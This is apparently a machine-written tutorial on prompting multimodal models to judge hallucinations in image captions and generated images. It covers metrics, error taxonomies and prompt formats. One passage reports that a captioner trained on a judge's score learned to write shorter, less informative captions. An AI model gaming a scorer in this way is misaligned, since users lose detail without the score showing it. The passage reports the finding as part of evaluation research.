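# Prompting multimodal models to judge hallucination in image captions and generated images

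## What is being judged, and why multimodal models are used for it

Multimodal models are language models that accept images as well as text and answer in text. People use them to check the output of other AI systems, including captioners, which turn an image into a description, and text-to-image models, which turn a description (the prompt) into an image. Both sometimes produce content that has no basis in their input or contradicts it, which researchers call hallucination. To check for it, one can give a multimodal model the image, the text and written instructions, and ask for a verdict. This model is the judge, and the model whose output it assesses is the generator.

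*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that the captioner Neural Baby Talk described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although the photograph contains no bench. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) shows an error in a generated image, where the prompt asks for a computer mouse to the right of a book and the text-to-image model draws the mouse above the book. In both cases, the checker has to decide whether an image and a piece of text agree.

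A caption is judged against the image it describes, while a generated image is judged against its prompt, and this changes what counts as an error. A caption is a summary, so it may leave things out, but mentioning a bench that isn't in the image is an error. A generated image has to contain things the prompt never mentioned, such as a surface for a book to lie on, but leaving out a mouse that the prompt asked for is an error.

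Chen and colleagues define hallucination the same way in both directions, as any inconsistency between the output and either its input or established knowledge about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with the input, and factuality is agreement with facts about the world. The bench and the mouse are failures of faithfulness. A captioner that identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids fails on factuality, and so does an image model that draws a laser beam entering glass without bending, even if every object in the prompt is present. A judge can in principle check faithfulness from the image and the text alone, but checking factuality also requires knowledge that neither contains.

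### The older automatic measures

For years researchers scored captions by comparing their words with captions people had written for the same image. CIDEr, a standard measure of this kind, rewards shared phrases, especially rare ones. It gave the bench caption 0.87 and a rival system's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues also found that training a captioner to raise its CIDEr score could make hallucination worse. For one captioner, TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

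Their alternative was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which counts invented objects directly:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

A program splits the caption into words and uses a list of synonyms to map them onto the 80 object types of MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. "Player", for instance, becomes "person". An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the photograph's labels nor in the captions people wrote for it. The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, one of which is hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 1/3.

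CHAIR is transparent, needs little compute and works for those 80 types. But *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that it depends on a list of categories fixed in advance, so it misses an invented object outside the list, such as a lantern. Because CHAIR checks only whether an object exists, it misses wrong colours, counts and positions. It also needs labels for every image. An object detector can supply them, but *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the detector's coverage and accuracy then limit CHAIR's.

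CLIPScore removed the need for labels. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image–caption pairs collected from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each reduces its input to a single vector, here 512 numbers, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. The score depends only on the angle between the caption's vector c and the image's vector v:

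CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In practice the cosines ran from about zero to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over a more readable range, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. CLIPScore is reference-free, meaning that it uses the image and the text but no human-written caption. It still tracked human ratings better than the measures that used human captions. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on pairs of captions where one caption had a noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

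Noun swaps are the easy case. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but false detail to each of a set of short, correct descriptions. A sound measure should rate the longer text lower. On MSCOCO photographs, CLIP did so only 34.0% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and 27.8% of the time when the false detail was a relation between two things. For example, CLIP can score "a dog on a skateboard" higher than "a dog" for a picture of a dog on the ground.

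The two results are compatible. In the noun-swap test, only one of the captions has the right noun, so a rough match of topic is enough. In the half-truth test, the false text contains everything in the true one, plus more words that suit the scene. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP's vectors as something like a bag of words, which keeps the contents of the scene but mostly loses the links between them, so "red car and blue cat" is hard to tell from "blue car and red cat". Across 16 sets of tests, Kargi and colleagues put CLIP at 65.0% on recognising objects, 39.3% on attaching an attribute to the right object and 34.3% on counting. Some of these tests offer more than two captions, so guessing would score below 50% on those. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP is also weak on negation.

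Some of this comes from CLIP's training. When Kargi and colleagues trained it further on correct and falsified versions of individual caption parts, the half-truth figure rose to 76.4%, with the architecture and scoring unchanged. Even so, a similarity score is one number for the whole text, so a low score doesn't show which detail is wrong.

### How a multimodal model produces a verdict

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a multimodal model, in which a vision encoder processes the image, an interface converts the result into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes the converted result. The model does not compress the image into one vector before the text comes in.

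*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model of that name, gives the figures for one such system. The encoder cuts a 448×448-pixel image into 32×32 = 1,024 patches of 14×14 pixels, then merges each block of four. That leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 28×28 pixels. A token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or a piece of one. Further layers turn each visual token into a vector of the same length as a text token's. Larger images get more tokens, up to 4,096, which cover about 3.2 million pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph therefore loses nearly three quarters of its pixels before it reaches the language model. A bird 20 pixels wide may share one token with the branch behind it.

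Some newer models drop the separate encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified passes merged patches of raw pixels through a lightweight projection, with one token for each 48×48 region.

Either way, the visual and text tokens form one sequence, and the model's layers combine information across it. When the model processes "to the right of", it can use information from the image regions that contain the mouse and the book. CLIP instead encodes the image and the text separately, and compares the two vectors only at the end.

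The model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary (202,048 of them in Muse Glimmer) coming next in its answer. Suppose the instruction is to answer Yes if the caption matches the image and No if it does not, and the model gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.20. Dividing 0.60 by their sum, 0.80, gives a score of 0.75 for a match. Saito and colleagues instead prompted their judges to write an alignment score from 0 to 100, which works even where a provider does not expose token probabilities. Neither score is necessarily the probability that the verdict is right. The 0.75 describes the model's next word, and finding out whether three quarters of such answers are correct requires comparing them with human labels.

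### Why prompting took over, and the problem it brings

A prompted judge is not limited to a list of 80 objects. It can check details such as a lantern, a brand name or the direction a chameleon is facing, as long as its training covered such things. It also needs no training for the task, because its instructions are written in ordinary prose. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) prompted Gemma 3, an open Google model, with a definition of hallucination as text that "states information that contradicts the image", and had it choose among six labels, the first of which was for things that are not in the image. Users can change the definition by editing the prompt. The judge can also explain its decision in words, for example by identifying a bench as the error, and a person can check that explanation against the picture.

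The same set-up works for judging both captions and generated images. Saito and colleagues ran prompted judges on captions and on images from five text-to-image models. Judges can also check a caption claim by claim, or turn the prompt for a generated image into questions about that image.

Multimodal models are themselves known to hallucinate, which is a problem when they are used as judges. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 2,170 questions about images and recorded overall hallucination rates of 34.6% for GLM-4.6V-Flash and 47.3% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. These rates count factual errors and failures to resist misleading instructions as well as visual errors, so they probably overstate how often a judge would misread a plain visual claim. Newer models did not reliably hallucinate less. Qwen3-VL-8B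 hallucinated more than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (32.7% against 29.8%), although the newer model does better on standard tests of visual question answering, and GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1.

Later models still misreport images. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, gave GPT-6.1 a synthetic scene of 173 shapes and asked it to list them and count each type. The list was correct, with 173 entries that each matched a different shape, but the counts in the same response added up to 188. Over 50 such scenes, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists, and its counts were wrong in 19 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and got the counts wrong every time. These scenes are far more crowded than most photographs, but the results are a concern for judging because a verdict is also a summary, and a model could get it wrong even when its response contains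 the correct information.

Judging may be easier than captioning, because a captioner has to choose what to mention and can make a mistake at any word, while a judge only has to check a specific claim. But being given the claim can also bias the judge toward accepting it. Bai and colleagues report that multimodal models tend to answer "Yes" to users' questions, and link this to training data in which the right answer is rarely "No". When a judge is asked whether a text matches an image, each wrong "Yes" is a missed hallucination. Researchers compare judges with people because argument alone can't settle which effect is larger.

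### How to express a judge's accuracy

Suppose a person has labelled 100 caption sentences, finding 20 with a hallucination and 80 correct, and a judge goes through the same 100:

| | Person: hallucinated | Person: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 15 | 8 |
| Judge passes it | 5 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of correct sentences that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Describing a judge requires both measures, since a judge that flags every sentence has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

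The judge and the person agree on 87 of 100 sentences (15 that both flag and 72 that neither flags), but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The judge flags 23% of the sentences and the person 20%, so if they flagged independently they would agree on 0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80 = 66.2%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.87 − 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that never flags anything.

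AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits judges that give a score. It is the chance that a random correct item scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose three correct sentences score 90, 80 and 60, and two hallucinated ones score 70 and 30. The correct sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 60 against 70, so the AUROC is 83%. A variant of CLIP trained specifically on composition averaged an AUROC of 52% on the captions that Saito and colleagues collected.

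AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing judges, but anyone who uses a judge has to choose one. If the judge in that example flags every sentence that scores below 50, it catches one of the two hallucinations and raises no false alarms. If the threshold is 75, it catches both but also flags a correct sentence.

False alarms make up a larger share of what a judge flags as generators improve. Saito and colleagues had people check GPT-5's captions, and 6.5% of the sentences contained hallucinations. At that rate, 65 of every 1,000 sentences would be wrong. The judge from the table, with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would catch about 49 of them and also flag about 94 correct sentences.

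## Defining a hallucination and writing the judge's instructions

Suppose a captioner writes "A teacher in a blue shirt stands beside three bicycles", and the photograph shows a man in a blue shirt beside three bicycles, with a plain wall behind them. The caption is consistent with the photograph, but nothing in the photograph shows that the man is a teacher. Whether the caption contains a hallucination depends on the definition, and the judge has only the definition in its prompt and any tendencies from its training to go on.

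### What the definition has to settle

A description that calls a man a teacher can be unsupported by the image without being contradicted by it. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* introduced SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 answers to questions about images, and its guidelines instructed human annotators to mark anything the image does not support. Under these guidelines, "a beach in Thailand" is an error if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, and "teacher" is fine if the man is in front of a classroom of students.

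Their Gemma 3 prompt defined a hallucination more narrowly, as text that "contradicts the image". The Thai beach doesn't contradict anything in the image, so a judge that took this wording literally would pass a sentence that the annotators had to mark. It's unclear how much this mattered. Gemma 3 missed many hallucinations in a random sample, as expected from the narrow wording, but it also raised many false alarms among the answers it had selected for labelling, which the wording doesn't explain.

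Examples in the guidelines do not fully settle which inferences count as hallucinations. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä et al., 2026) found that annotators had marked some correct guesses about where a photograph was taken as hallucinations in the SHEEP dataset. A judge that recognises a coastline may therefore disagree with an annotator who doesn't. One partial remedy is to accept an inference only when the judge can name a visible detail that supports it.

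The instructions also need a rule for hedged wording. The SHEEP annotators left phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked and assessed the hedged claim itself. Without a rule like this, a captioner could avoid being marked wrong by adding "possibly" to every claim.

Other claims are impossible to check because the object is too small, or because they concern something a photograph can't show, such as a smell. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues had annotators label such sentences "unknown" and then left them out of the evaluation. The SHEEP guidelines generally count unverifiable factual claims as hallucinations. To see what this does to a measured rate, suppose that 100 caption sentences include 8 that contradict their images and 10 that the images can't settle:

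| Rule for the 10 unsettled sentences | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 8 of 100, or 8% |
| Leave them out | 8 of 90, or 8.9% |
| Count them as hallucinations | 18 of 100, or 18% |

Every row uses the same captions. Only the human annotators could label a sentence "unknown", and Saito and colleagues' judges had to score every sentence. New captions given to such a judge will include sentences like those the benchmark removed.

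Omissions are errors only in generated images. The SHEEP annotators, who assessed answers about existing images, ignored them. For both captions and generated images, Saito and colleagues asked whether the image correctly shows all the details in the text. By that test, a generated image is wrong if it lacks a requested object, but a caption can leave details out.

Checking the image for each detail in the prompt reveals little about content the prompt didn't request. Such content is usually harmless. It is an error only when it conflicts with the prompt, such as a third cow when the prompt asked for two, or a pedestrian on a street meant to be empty. Instructions for judging generated images should therefore include a check for these conflicts and allow other additions.

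### Two sets of error labels

Saito and colleagues sorted hallucinations into eight main types. SHEEP has five, which also served as the labels in SHROOM-Visions, a contest in which, as Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, explain, systems had to mark the hallucinated characters in an answer and give the type of each error. The two schemes line up roughly as follows:

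| Error | HalDec-Bench | SHROOM-Visions |
|---|---|---|
| A bird that isn't there | Illusion | Invention |
| A dog called a cat | Object | Mischaracterization |
| A red car called blue | Attribute | Mischaracterization |
| A man "riding" the horse he stands next to | Relation | Mischaracterization |
| A cup "on the table" that is on the floor | Location | Mischaracterization |
| A person "facing left" who faces right | Direction | Mischaracterization |
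| "Three people" where there are two | Number | Miscounting |
| A misread shop sign | Text | OCR problem |

OCR stands for optical character recognition, the reading of text in images. SHROOM-Visions also has an "other" label, for use as rarely as possible.

The shorter SHROOM-Visions scheme merges five of the HalDec-Bench types into mischaracterization. Its designers kept it compact so that annotators could apply it reliably to individual words, but it gives less diagnostic detail. Judges in HalDec-Bench were weakest on direction and number, and the SHROOM-Visions labels would hide the weakness on direction in a much larger category.

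Even with five labels, some errors are hard to classify. Calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterization, because the van is there, while mentioning a bus on an empty road is an invention. If a road has a van in the distance and the caption mentions a bus, the label depends on whether "bus" refers to the van, which nobody can observe. Annotators often disagreed with the Gemma 3 judge, or with the person who wrote the error, about which of these two labels applied. The guidelines do settle some overlapping cases. A misread number on a sign is an OCR problem, and words quoted from a sign that doesn't exist are an invention.

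Chen and colleagues use three broader levels for both captions and generated images. The object level covers an object's type, number and position; the attribute level covers properties such as colour, shape and posture; and the scene level covers relations and events. If the prompt describes an oval clock and the image model draws a triangular one, that is an attribute error. Broad levels are useful for comparing hallucinations in captions with those in generated images, but they give a judge little guidance on what to look for.

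The type labels can still serve as a checklist when only a verdict is needed, but whether a checklist improves detection is an open question. Saito and colleagues list no types in their scoring prompt and only ask for a low score if the sentence describes the image incorrectly.

### Strict and lenient wording

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether its next answer will contain a hallucination. To label eight models' answers to 10,000 questions about images, the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 received the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, but not the image. The instructions, which the researchers call lenient, told it to output "1" only if the answer invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely incorrect, and "0" otherwise.

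For example, a model might be asked "Is there a dog?" about a photograph of a dog with no bicycle in it, and answer "Yes, a brown dog lying next to a bicycle". An annotator following the SHEEP guidelines would mark the bicycle. GPT-4 has only the reference answer, "Yes", to compare with the model's answer, and the two agree. The rule against invented objects applies in principle, but GPT-4 can't tell that the bicycle is invented, so it will probably output the default "0".

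Under this rule, the eight models' average hallucination rate ranged from 6.1% to 13.5%, depending on the type of question. A stricter prompt would probably have produced higher rates, but Kogilathota and colleagues didn't test one, so we don't know how much higher. The difference may be small for their data, since about two thirds of the questions called for a yes or no, which leaves less room for invented side details than a long caption does. In a check on 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply the definition, but it doesn't show whether the definition catches everything a user would call a hallucination.

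Ehsan and colleagues' prompt has the opposite default. It instructs the judge to check every claim and "MARK anything not clearly supported", to mark doubtful words with low confidence instead of skipping them, and to leave an answer unmarked only if the image supports all of it. Because doubtful claims are marked under this kind of prompt but not under the first, hallucination rates measured with the two are not comparable, even for the same judge and captions.

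### Answer formats

The most compact format is a single symbol. GPT-4 returned "0" or "1" in the HALP work, and Gemma 3 returned one letter for the error type, with no reasoning, because it was used to sort a large number of answers cheaply. A program can easily read such output, but users can't adjust the balance between missed errors and false alarms afterward unless the provider exposes the probabilities of the possible answers.

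A score from 0 to 100 lets the user choose the threshold later. Saito and colleagues asked for the score first and an explanation afterwards, in a machine-readable format. Their program filled in 50 when it couldn't find a score, which happened less than 5% of the time for the models in their main comparison. A bigger problem is that the numbers have no fixed meaning. A score of 60 could mean that the sentence is probably right, or that it is certainly wrong about something minor. Llama-4's scores for GPT-4o's captions clustered near 0 and 100, so much of the scale went unused.

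Ehsan and colleagues had their judges choose from three confidence levels, which stood for one, two or all three members of a human panel agreeing that the words were hallucinated. A user can therefore check the judge's confidence against real annotators.

**Averaging over token probabilities.** Written scores also produce many ties, and FLEUR, a reference-free caption measure from 2024, reduces them with what it calls score smoothing. The judge writes a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.85. For each decimal place, FLEUR then takes the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each. If p₁(d) is the probability of digit d in the first decimal place and p₂(d) its probability in the second, the smoothed score is

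score = 0.1 × Σ d·p₁(d) + 0.01 × Σ d·p₂(d)

where both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the judge gives the first place 7 with probability 0.3, 8 with 0.6 and 9 with 0.1, and the second place 0 with probability 0.4 and 5 with 0.6. Taking the likeliest digit each time, it writes 0.85. The first average is 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.8, the second is 0 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the smoothed score is 0.78 + 0.03 = 0.81.

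For another caption, the judge might also write 0.85, with the same probabilities for the second digit but with 8 at 0.6 and 9 at 0.4 for the first. The first digit's average is then 8.4 and the smoothed score is 0.87, so smoothing distinguishes two captions that have the same written score. The smoothed score only approximates the average of all the scores the judge might have written, because the model computes the second digit's probabilities after it has written the first. A score of exactly 1.0 doesn't fit the formula and needs separate handling.

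**Reasons before the verdict.** A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't affect it. Saito and colleagues tested whether it helps to reverse the order, with two or three sentences of reasons and then the score, while leaving the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. This is step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought. The table gives the AUROC for captions from six captioners and images from two text-to-image models:

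| Source of the text or image | Llama-4 (109B), score first | Llama-4 (109B), reasons first | GPT-4.1-mini, score first | GPT-4.1-mini, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT captions | 80.7 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| LLaVA captions | 78.6 | 80.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2 captions | 77.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o captions | 67.5 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| CogVLM captions | 77.2 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
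| Llama-4 captions | 59.9 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 81.1 | 80.8 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 images | 64.7 | 65.1 | 56.1 | 56.2 |

Llama-4 gained a little over two points on average across the six captioners when asked to give its reasons first. GPT-4.1-mini's gains and losses on captions cancelled out, and the losses were on two of the captioners whose errors were hardest to detect. Asking for reasons first is therefore a reasonable default, but it doesn't reliably improve results. Both judges date from 2025, and many newer models reason before answering even without being told to, so the difference may be smaller for them.

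Written reasons differ from run to run, so using several runs can improve the judge's scores. Saito and colleagues ran Llama-4 on each sentence several times, with settings that made its wording more random, and averaged the scores. Five runs raised the AUROC for GPT-4o's captions from 71.1% to 74.4%, and ten runs raised it to 75.0%. AUROC rose for all six captioners, by about 2.5 points on average with five runs and 3 points with ten. Averaging thus helped at least as much as the reasoning itself. Five runs take five times as much computation, but unlike score smoothing, averaging doesn't require access to token probabilities.

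**Marked spans.** The judge can also copy out the text and mark the wrong words, as in "A [red] bird singing in a tree". This is the most useful format for someone correcting the caption, and it converts easily into a verdict because any sentence with a mark counts as flagged. Deciding where the error begins and ends is difficult. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators should mark as few characters as would need changing, and Ehsan and colleagues' prompt has a similar rule.

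Judges do poorly when they have to mark the erroneous span. Saito and colleagues gave them sentences that contained an error, and the prompt made this clear. Only 24.2% of the spans marked by the best judge they tested, Llama-4 (400B), matched a human-marked span, even though a 30% overlap was enough to count as a match. A marked span may therefore point a reviewer to the wrong word even when the sentence does contain an error.

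### How much text to show the judge

Caption sentences often depend on earlier ones. For example, "It is next to a kid" means little without the earlier sentence introducing the cat that "it" refers to. To test whether this context helps a judge, Saito and colleagues added the preceding sentences to the prompt and named the sentence to be judged.

The extra text didn't help overall. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose from 81.5% to 82.6% on ShareGPT captions but fell from 81.1% to 79.5% on CogVLM's. For Llama-4 (109B), the CogVLM figure fell from 77.2% to 73.5%. Some of Llama-4's losses came from more answers in a format the program couldn't read, but GPT-5-mini had no such failures. If a sentence opens with a pronoun, it is probably safer to replace the pronoun with its noun, such as "it" with "the cat", and show the judge that sentence alone, although Saito and colleagues didn't test this.

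### Worked examples in the prompt

Examples can fill gaps that definitions leave. Ehsan and colleagues, who entered SHROOM-Visions as the team vroom-vroom, put six annotated answers in the prompt for their judge, Gemma-4. In each example, tags around the hallucinated words gave the error type and how much the annotators agreed. The judge had to copy a new answer exactly, adding only tags of the same kind.

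The six examples were different for each new item. A program compared the item with the annotated training data and picked the closest matches, using

similarity = 0.5 × image similarity + 0.3 × answer similarity + 0.2 × question similarity

Each part is the cosine between two vectors, which CLIP produces for images and a text model produces for answers and questions. Suppose one candidate has image, answer and question similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and another has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The first scores 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.76 and the second 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.75, so the first ranks higher because its image is more similar, even though its answer is less similar.

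The team compared this judge with four others that they had fine-tuned, which means trained further on the annotated data. Overlap is the number of characters that both judge and annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Correlation measures how well the judge's confidence in each character follows the share of annotators who marked it. These are averages over the four languages of the contest:

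| Judge | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4, six examples in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.6, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-Small, fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The prompted Gemma-4 located errors almost as well as the fine-tuned version, and better than the other three. Its confidence was less accurate than the fine-tuned version's. On invented content, its confidence in a character was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.33.

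The team didn't run Gemma-4 without the examples, or with six examples chosen at random, so it's unclear how much the examples helped. Much of the result might come from the long, careful instructions or from Gemma-4 itself.

The choice of examples could even have done some harm by biasing the judge toward marking errors in correct answers. Every example contained at least three hallucinated spans, so none showed a correct answer left unmarked. In the contest's test data, between 15.5% and 25.5% of answers had no marks, depending on the language. A prompt writer can easily add examples without errors, and ideally one that shows how to handle a doubtful claim correctly.

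### A complete prompt

The prompt below is for one caption sentence and draws on the evidence above. Nobody has measured its accuracy as a whole.

| Instruction to the judge | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| You will see an image and one sentence from its caption. Check the sentence against the image. | Earlier sentences didn't help the judges that Saito and colleagues tested. |
| List each separate claim in the sentence. Ignore anything the sentence leaves out. | One wrong detail can hide among several correct ones, and an omission is not a hallucination in a caption. |
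| Look for things that are not there, a wrong identity, colour, size or action, a wrong number, misread text, and a wrong position, relation or direction. | This covers the HalDec-Bench types, including number and direction, which judges often miss. |
| For each claim, first describe in a few words what the image shows. Then write SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or CANNOT TELL. | A description can influence the label only if it comes first, and named labels have a clearer meaning than a score of 60. |
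| Write CANNOT TELL if the detail is too small, blurred or hidden, or if an image could not show it. | Without this label, the judge would have to guess. |
| Accept an inference only if you can name something visible that supports it. If you can't, and nothing contradicts it, write CANNOT TELL. Judge a claim with "seems" or "possibly" as if those words were missing. | This follows the SHEEP guidelines on professions, places and hedged claims. |
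| After CONTRADICTED or CANNOT TELL, copy the fewest words that would have to change. | A reviewer can go straight to the suspected error. |
| Do not give an overall verdict. | A program can work out the verdict from the labels. |

The last instruction is there because a model can get a summary wrong even when its own list is right, as GPT-6.1 did with the shapes. A simple rule is safer where one will do, and the user can change it without running the judge again. Under a strict rule, the program flags the sentence if any claim is labeled CONTRADICTED or CANNOT TELL; under a lenient rule, it does so only if a claim is labeled CONTRADICTED.

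For "A teacher in a blue shirt stands beside three bicycles", a judge that followed the instructions correctly would produce something like this:

| Claim | What the image shows | Label | Words to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is a teacher | A man by a plain wall, no classroom or pupils | CANNOT TELL | "teacher" |
| The shirt is blue | A blue shirt | SUPPORTED | |
| The person stands beside bicycles | A man standing to the left of some bicycles | SUPPORTED | |
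| There are three bicycles | Three bicycles | SUPPORTED | |

The strict rule flags the sentence because of "teacher", and the lenient rule passes it. If the photograph showed only two bicycles, both rules would flag it.

The strict rule suits someone filtering captions for training data who can discard some good ones without much harm. The lenient rule is better when a person has to review every flag, or when readers of the captions expect some ordinary guesswork. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should publish the rule with it.

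For a generated image, the sentence comes from the prompt that produced it. A requested object that is clearly missing gets the label CONTRADICTED. The instruction about omissions changes to "Ignore additions unless they conflict with the prompt", and the judge needs the whole prompt to apply it, because an addition may conflict with another sentence. The instruction about inferences also needs care. If the user asks for a teacher without specifying how to show one, a man by a plain wall might be a fair attempt or a failure, depending on how clearly the user expects the picture to show that he is a teacher.

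## Judging a caption against its image

A judge can give one verdict on the whole caption, one on each sentence, or one on each atomic claim, the smallest statement that can be checked on its own. Suppose a captioner writes "A woman in a green apron stands behind a fruit stall. Four crates of oranges sit in front of her. A grey cat sleeps under the stall." The photograph matches this description except that it shows three crates and the cat is awake.

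| Sentence | Atomic claims | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a woman. The woman wears an apron. The apron is green. The woman stands behind a stall. The stall sells fruit. | None |
| 2 | There are crates. The crates hold oranges. There are four crates. The crates are in front of the woman. | There are four crates. |
| 3 | There is a cat. The cat is grey. The cat is under the stall. The cat is asleep. | The cat is asleep. |

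A perfect judge would flag the caption as a whole, two of its three sentences, and two of its 13 claims. The hallucination rate is therefore 100%, 67% or 15%, depending on whether the unit is the caption, the sentence or the claim, so a published rate means little unless readers know which unit it uses.

### One verdict on the whole caption

Judging a whole caption takes only one call to the judge, but a yes-or-no answer gives little information about a long caption. Saito and colleagues found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 49% of ten-sentence captions would contain at least one, and a perfect judge would flag those captions without showing where the errors were.

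A score can separate a caption with one mistake from a caption that is mostly wrong, but many scoring prompts mix accuracy with other qualities. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) prints a prompt for GPT-4.1 that asks for several scores from 1 to 5, including one for faithfulness to the image (weight 0.35) and one for coverage of its main content (weight 0.20). On these two criteria, a caption with 5 for faithfulness and 3 for coverage earns 1.75 + 0.60 = 2.35 points, while a less faithful caption with 4 and 5 earns more, 1.40 + 1.00 = 2.40. The faithfulness score also counts omissions, because the prompt describes a 3 as having "some noticeable mistakes or omissions".

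A judge that scores only the overall impression can also reward a captioner for saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a captioner to raise the 0-to-10 score that Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave its captions. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what the images showed. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to avoid false statements, but they can't tell from the score that the captions have lost detail.

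### Sentences and atomic claims

Judging the market caption sentence by sentence takes three calls, each with the image attached. A reviewer then knows to look at the second and third sentences, but not which words are wrong. A sentence with one false detail also gets the same verdict as a sentence with four. Saito and colleagues found that asking the judge to mark which words are wrong is unreliable, so it may be safer to split the sentence before judging it.

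A language model can do the splitting from the text alone. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) shows how with "He is tall, thin, and pale", which becomes "He is tall", "He is thin" and "He is pale". A multimodal model then receives the image and the question "True or False?" followed by one claim. The method turns the probabilities of the two answers into a hallucination score:

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

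Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "True" and 0.05 to "False", the difference is 0.85 and h is 0.16. With 0.55 and 0.40, the difference is 0.15 and h rises to 1.90. The method keeps a claim if h is below a threshold. Once "False" is the likelier answer, h is at its maximum, so the score ranks doubtful claims but doesn't distinguish a probably false claim from a certainly false one.

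Splitting a caption into claims that are too small can hide an error. If the caption is "The man has a red umbrella and the woman a blue one" but the colours in the picture are the other way round, "There is a red umbrella" and "The man has an umbrella" are both true, while "The man's umbrella is red" is false. A splitting prompt should ask for claims that keep each detail attached to its object and use nouns instead of pronouns.

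Claims also overlap, so one invention can count several times. If the market photograph had no cat, every claim in the third sentence would be false, bringing the caption's total to 5 false claims out of 13.

The choice of unit affects the judge's measured accuracy as well. Suppose a judge checks the 13 claims and correctly rejects "There are four crates", but accepts "The cat is asleep" and wrongly rejects "The apron is green". A program then flags any sentence with a rejected claim, and flags the caption if it contains a flagged sentence:

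| Unit | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rejects "green" and "four", accepts the rest | 11 of 13, or 85% |
| Sentence | Flags sentences 1 and 2, passes sentence 3 | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Whole caption | Flags it | 1 of 1, or 100% |

The whole-caption verdict is right even though the judge missed one of the two errors and flagged a correct claim. The sentence verdicts look much worse than the claim verdicts because each mistake about a claim makes the verdict on its whole sentence wrong.

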